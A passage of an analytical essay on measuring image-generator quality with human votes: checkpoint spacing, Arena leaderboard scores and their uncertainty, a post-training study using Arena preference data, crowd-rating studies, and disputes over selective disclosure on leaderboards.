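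The formula from the language-model experiments suggests how far apart the checks can be. At x times the best distance, the generator keeps a share of x(1 − ln x) of the maximum gain, which is 89% at 1.5 times the best distance and 61% at twice that distance. If people check each time d has grown by half, at least one checkpoint near the peak will have 97% or more of the maximum gain. Votes may not separate the best checkpoint from its neighbour, but in that case choosing the wrong one loses little of the gain.

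If the model ends training ten times as far from the original as it was at the first check, this schedule requires seven checks. Each check needs 260 judgements to detect a 60% win rate, so all seven would cost about $91 at $0.05 per judgement. Detecting a 55% win rate would raise the total to about $370. Nobody has shown that image generators follow the same curve, so a team should space its checks more closely until it knows how its own generator behaves.

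A developer can avoid interrupting training for the checks by saving checkpoints often and asking people to judge their images later, though this risks wasting some computing time. An earlier check makes sense if the training score keeps rising while other scores fall. Each check should include several images per prompt, made from different seeds, so that raters can notice a loss of variety.

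## Public voting sites as evidence

Developers can get human judgements without recruiting raters by putting a generator on a public voting site, or arena. One such site, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It supplied the chatbot votes that Lee analysed, and its image leaderboard draws on millions of votes. Chance errors are small with that many votes, but the voters may still be unusual and the comparisons may be unfair.

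### From votes to scores

On a public voting site, a user writes a prompt, two generators each make an image for it, and the user votes for the better image without seeing the generators' names. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and gives each generator an Elo score with an uncertainty interval. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described this method for chatbots after collecting more than 240,000 votes. The site can compare two generators that have never been paired, because each generator's score comes from its results against the others.

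According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a generator needs at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it. The site may show some generators more often than others, but it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores.

In the June standings from Arena (2026), OpenAI's best generator had a score of 1384 ± 6 and the runner-up, from Reve, had 1280 ± 11. The gap of 104 points converts to a win rate:

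1/(1 + 10^(−104/400)) = 65%

If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 11²), or about 13 points, so the win rate is between 63% and 66%. Further down the ranking, four generators scored from 1057 to 1061, each ± 3, and Arena gave all four a possible rank from 47th to 50th.

These intervals cover only the luck of which votes came in. Different voters, prompts or settings could move a score much further.

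### Training a generator on the site's votes

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Arena researchers also used the site's votes to train two open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and then tested them on the site.

The team trained its reward model on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. It removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to score the winning image in each pair higher. During training, the team slightly altered the images' colours and added noise to make the scores less sensitive to such details.

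This reward alone did not produce a better generator. The team trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, which imitates high-scoring images and avoids low-scoring ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared five checkpoints with the original model on 1,000 prompts. The best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons. With PickScore as the reward, the best won 46.1%. In both runs, the reward kept rising while faithfulness fell below the original's and kept falling. The images gained generic decoration and lost things specified in the prompts. Ideogram-4 did much worse, with win rates of 26.6% after training on Arena's reward model and 33.4% after training on PickScore.

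The team therefore added two checklists. The first uses 182,230 yes-or-no questions to check faithfulness to 10,000 training prompts. A generator can pass such questions by adding objects that make the right answer obvious. Given a prompt for children's toys formed by the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained this way also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

The second checklist penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts that an AI classifier labels as strict, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". A prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so the penalty doesn't apply. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, and their labels matched the classifier's on 89.5% of them. When the team applied the penalty to every prompt, the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%.

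Each reward is first converted to the number of standard deviations above or below the batch average. The total is

R = preference + faithfulness + g · constraints

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

The researchers examined 205 failures of the trained generator and found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled text, and a photographic look when the prompt specified an illustration. They added a detector for each. If a detector finds its fault, the program sets any positive preference score to zero. For example, an image that scores 1.5 for preference, 0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for constraints would total 1.7, but a detected fault reduces the total to 0.2. Avoiding the fault earns no bonus, so training is less likely to teach the generator tricks that fool the detector. The win rate was 63.5% with this veto and 52.6% when the team used a bonus instead.

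| Training of FLUX.2-dev | Win rate against the original, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with the constraint checklist | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The Gemini figures are probably a little too high, because the team used Gemini's verdicts on the same prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, but the models trained with and without it failed on mostly different prompts, which may explain why averaging their weights helped.

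About 2% of the votes provided most of the benefit. With a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, the full set of rewards without the veto gave a win rate of 53.7%. The win rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with all 5 million or so. At $0.05 per judgement, 100,000 votes would cost $5,000 and 5 million would cost $250,000. The team ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the exact relationship between the number of votes and the win rate is uncertain.

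### What the leaderboard gains mean

Users of the site then compared the trained generators with others in blind votes. The table shows how many direct comparisons would be needed to detect each difference with 90% power.

| Generator | Original | Trained | Difference | Implied win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 ± 19 | 60% (57% to 62%) | 270 |
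| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 ± 14 | 53% (51% to 55%) | 3,200 |

The FLUX.2-dev result is some of the strongest evidence that training on human preferences can improve a recent generator. The voters wrote their own prompts, didn't know which generator made each image and had no part in developing the method. The team itself also ran both the original and trained versions, using the same settings.

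The win rates are still inferred from each generator's results against the rest of the site, so they are right only if the Bradley–Terry model fits. Comparing two new generators this way also takes about four times as many votes in total as a direct contest, if each faces opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known. In the June standings, generators with 2,500 to 3,500 votes had intervals of ± 10 or ± 11, so an interval of ± 13 suggests roughly 2,000 votes.

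The Ideogram-4 result is weaker than its interval implies, because the original's score came from its public entry on the site, while the team ran the trained version itself. Hosting can greatly affect a model's score. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, another site that ranks generators by Elo score, HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 985 ± 11 when hosted by Tencent Cloud and 944 ± 11 in a separate entry. That 41-point gap is twice Ideogram-4's gain. FLUX.2-dev may show a similar effect. Arena's June standings list what is probably its public version at 1149 ± 5, 16 points above the version the team ran. Measured from 1149, FLUX.2-dev's gain would be 53 points, or a win rate of 58%.

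The test is also partly circular, because the reward model was trained on Arena votes, the training prompts came from Arena's users, and Arena's voters judged the result. The votes in the test were new, so the generator hadn't memorised them, but the result mainly shows that it learned to make images that Arena users like. Gemini also rated the trained FLUX.2-dev better 60.1% of the time on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, so the improvement isn't limited to Arena's prompts. Finding out whether other people would also prefer its images would require votes from outside Arena.

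The researchers work for the company that runs the site, and the result makes its data look valuable. An independent team could partly repeat the work, because the recipe also did well with PickScore, which is public. With Gemini as the judge, the PickScore version had a lower win rate (62.6%) than the version using Arena's reward model, but with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it had a higher one (62.3%). So it is unclear how much Arena's millions of votes added.

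The leaderboard test also didn't include a generator trained on preferences alone, or best-of-N sampling from the original generator. The votes show that the whole recipe worked, but the evidence that training on preferences alone made the images worse comes from AI judges, whose instructions list faithfulness as the first criterion. Ordinary voters may care less about faithfulness.

### Who votes, and on what

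Even a large sample of Arena voters may differ from most people who use a generator at work, because Arena's visitors choose to come to the site. They may be more interested in AI or more easily impressed by striking images.

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 suggests how much the choice of voters can matter. In April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that the model led Arena by more than 240 points, which implies a win rate of 80% against the runner-up. On 5 May, Arena updated the score to reflect its "full user base" (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). By June, OpenAI's lead over Google's best generator was 115 points, or a win rate of 66%. Arena added no Google image generators in the meantime, so new competitors don't explain the smaller lead. The early votes probably came from an unrepresentative group of users, although other changes in how the site collected votes may have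 contributed.

A generator's score also depends on the mix of prompts. After analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena began to filter out about 15% of them, including requests for a CV or a video. The best generators' scores then rose and the weakest ones' fell, which would be expected if votes on meaningless prompts are close to random. Arena also introduced separate rankings for seven kinds of prompt. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits, while FLUX.2-dev did well on commercial design and lettering but poorly on portraits. A steered generator could therefore gain or lose points because users' interests had changed.

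Comparing voting sites gives a rough check on their results. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis put the higher-quality version of Ideogram 4.0 only 11 points above FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%. On Arena, the gap was 71 points, or 60%, using the FLUX.2-dev that the post-training team ran. Both sites ranked Ideogram higher, but a developer choosing between the two models would draw quite different conclusions from each site about how much the difference mattered.

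### A recruited crowd and fixed prompts

An alternative is to fix the prompts and recruit voters. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected more than 2 million votes on four generators using 282 prompts. They recruited 144,292 people in 145 countries through mobile apps. Both work for Rapidata, a company that supplies human judgements.

Each generator made four images per prompt, and every image was paired with each of the 12 images from the other generators. Twenty-six people judged each pair on each of three questions: which image they preferred, which looked more plausible, and which better matched the prompt. The app translated prompts into the user's language, delayed people who answered too quickly, and included some questions with obvious answers.

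Flux.1 came first on all three questions. Its Bradley–Terry score for preference was 29.86, compared with 24.17 for DALL-E 3, 23.98 for Midjourney and 21.99 for Stable Diffusion 3. A model's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of both scores, so Flux.1 would beat Stable Diffusion 3 in 58% of comparisons. Stable Diffusion 3 came last for preference but second for plausibility, a difference that Arena's single vote can't show.

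Voters didn't see the prompt when they judged preference and plausibility. This keeps the questions separate, but the preference votes then measure how much people like a picture, regardless of what the user asked for. On Arena, the voter wrote the prompt and knows what it meant.

The 2 million votes contain much less information than 2 million independent votes would. Each pair of generators received about 117,000 votes per question, but on only 282 prompts. If two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 2,820. A sample of that size is enough to detect a win rate of 53%, so Flux.1's lead in preference is secure, but DALL-E 3's win rate of 50.2% against Midjourney can't be distinguished from a tie.

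Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen later found that an error had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 prompts. They consider the error negligible, but it may have changed the ranking. Those prompts make up 6.7% of Stable Diffusion's comparisons. If Stable Diffusion lost nearly all of those comparisons, leaving them out would raise its preference win rate against Midjourney from 48% to about 51%, and it would no longer be last.

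Rapidata has an obvious interest in the paper, which recommends its service. The paper describes the voters as representative of the world, although Africa was overrepresented, Asia was underrepresented, and everyone used an app. Still, the company knows roughly where its voters live and can recruit more from a particular country. Having a recruited crowd judge images generated from a sample of real users' prompts would avoid some weaknesses of both approaches when testing a steered generator.

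### Ranking four images at once

*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows users images from four anonymous generators at once, to get more information from each visit. Users can pick the best or rank all four. The site estimates each generator's ability as μ, with uncertainty σ, and updates both after every vote. It ranks generators by μ − 3σ, so a new one with a few lucky wins doesn't go straight to the top.

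In a simulation with 50 generators, this system found the correct order after 716 votes, compared with 11,692 for a traditional Elo system that pairs generators at random. Li and colleagues describe this as 16.3 times faster, but little of the reduction comes from ranking four images. Their method needed about 1,500 votes when it showed two images at a time, and showing four roughly halved that number. If ranking four images takes a user twice as long as choosing between two, showing four saves almost no time.

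The traditional system is also a weak baseline because it adjusts scores after each vote and the scores keep fluctuating, whereas Arena fits all the votes together. The simulated voters were also unrealistically consistent. When the researchers added mistakes to a test of their scoring method, only 5% of results had the wrong winner, while Xu and colleagues' annotators disagreed with one another on about 35% of pairs.

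This matters most for adding a new generator, which took only about 30 votes in the simulation. Thirty votes on four images each include 90 comparisons with the new generator. Even if these were independent, they would reliably detect only a win rate of about 67% or higher, and a test of steering usually needs to detect win rates much closer to 50%.

The first 1,000 or so real votes came from professors and graduate students in the field, who were trained and told to weigh faithfulness and aesthetics equally. They were probably more careful than Arena's public voters, but their votes reflect that instruction as well as their own taste.

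### Private testing and selective disclosure

In the best-known criticism of arenas, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies privately test several versions of a language model and publish only the score of the version they chose. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The study covered 2 million comparisons of 243 models. Cohere, which took part in the research, also develops language models.

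Arena's operators objected in *Our Response* that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. The operators estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it fades as new votes come in. They also pointed out that their rules on testing before release had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer.

Both numbers can be right because they describe different situations. After 3,000 votes, a score typically has a standard error of about 5 points. If all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be about 8 points too high by luck with ten versions, and about 11 points too high with 50. For ten versions to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise. The versions would have to differ in quality, and most of the gain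 would be a real improvement for Arena's voters.

Users benefit from the gain only if the developer releases the version it tested. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, recalls that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one released to the public. Testing many versions also lets a company tune a model to Arena's voters, and no one can detect that from new votes by the same people.

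The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developer had tested more than ten in parallel, and the label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release. Arena lists only publicly available models, apart from some early releases, whose developers must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. But it still lets developers test several versions and gives them the results privately, and readers still can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

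*The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't study image generators, but the same rules and incentive apply to them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertised the generator's rank on 10 August 2026, the day Arena added a preview version to its leaderboard. The company had evidently obtained votes before the launch, but this doesn't show that it tested several versions.

Luck in picking the highest-scoring version is too small an effect to explain FLUX.2-dev's gain of 69 points, but it matters more for Ideogram-4. If the team had tried ten equally good trained versions of Ideogram-4, each with an interval of ± 13 points, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 10 points better than it was, which is half the reported gain.

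Access to data is probably a bigger issue for images. In its reply, Arena rejected the claim that training on its data greatly improves a model's results on the site, because the evidence came from 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The company's own post-training study now uses live votes to show that a generator trained on the site's prompts and votes can climb its image leaderboard. The higher rank may reflect a real improvement, but a rival without the same data could make equally good images for people who don't use the site and still rank lower.

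### The standings in late 2026

Arena continues to change which votes it counts. On 26 October 2026, it began to include votes on images that users compare in agent mode, where an AI system carries out longer tasks. Scores from before and after that date reflect somewhat different uses, so a developer should compare a steered generator with its original over the same period.

On 29 November, the Art category of Arena (2026) had 953,510 votes on 88 generators. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points, four ahead of GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at its medium setting. A four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes between the two models, and it would take about 79,000 such votes to detect that advantage.

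The best open generator in the category was Qwen-Image-2.1, which Arena listed at "86% of the frontier score". That percentage has no useful meaning because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Qwen-Image-2.1 trailed the leader by about 200 points, so it would win only about 24% of their comparisons.
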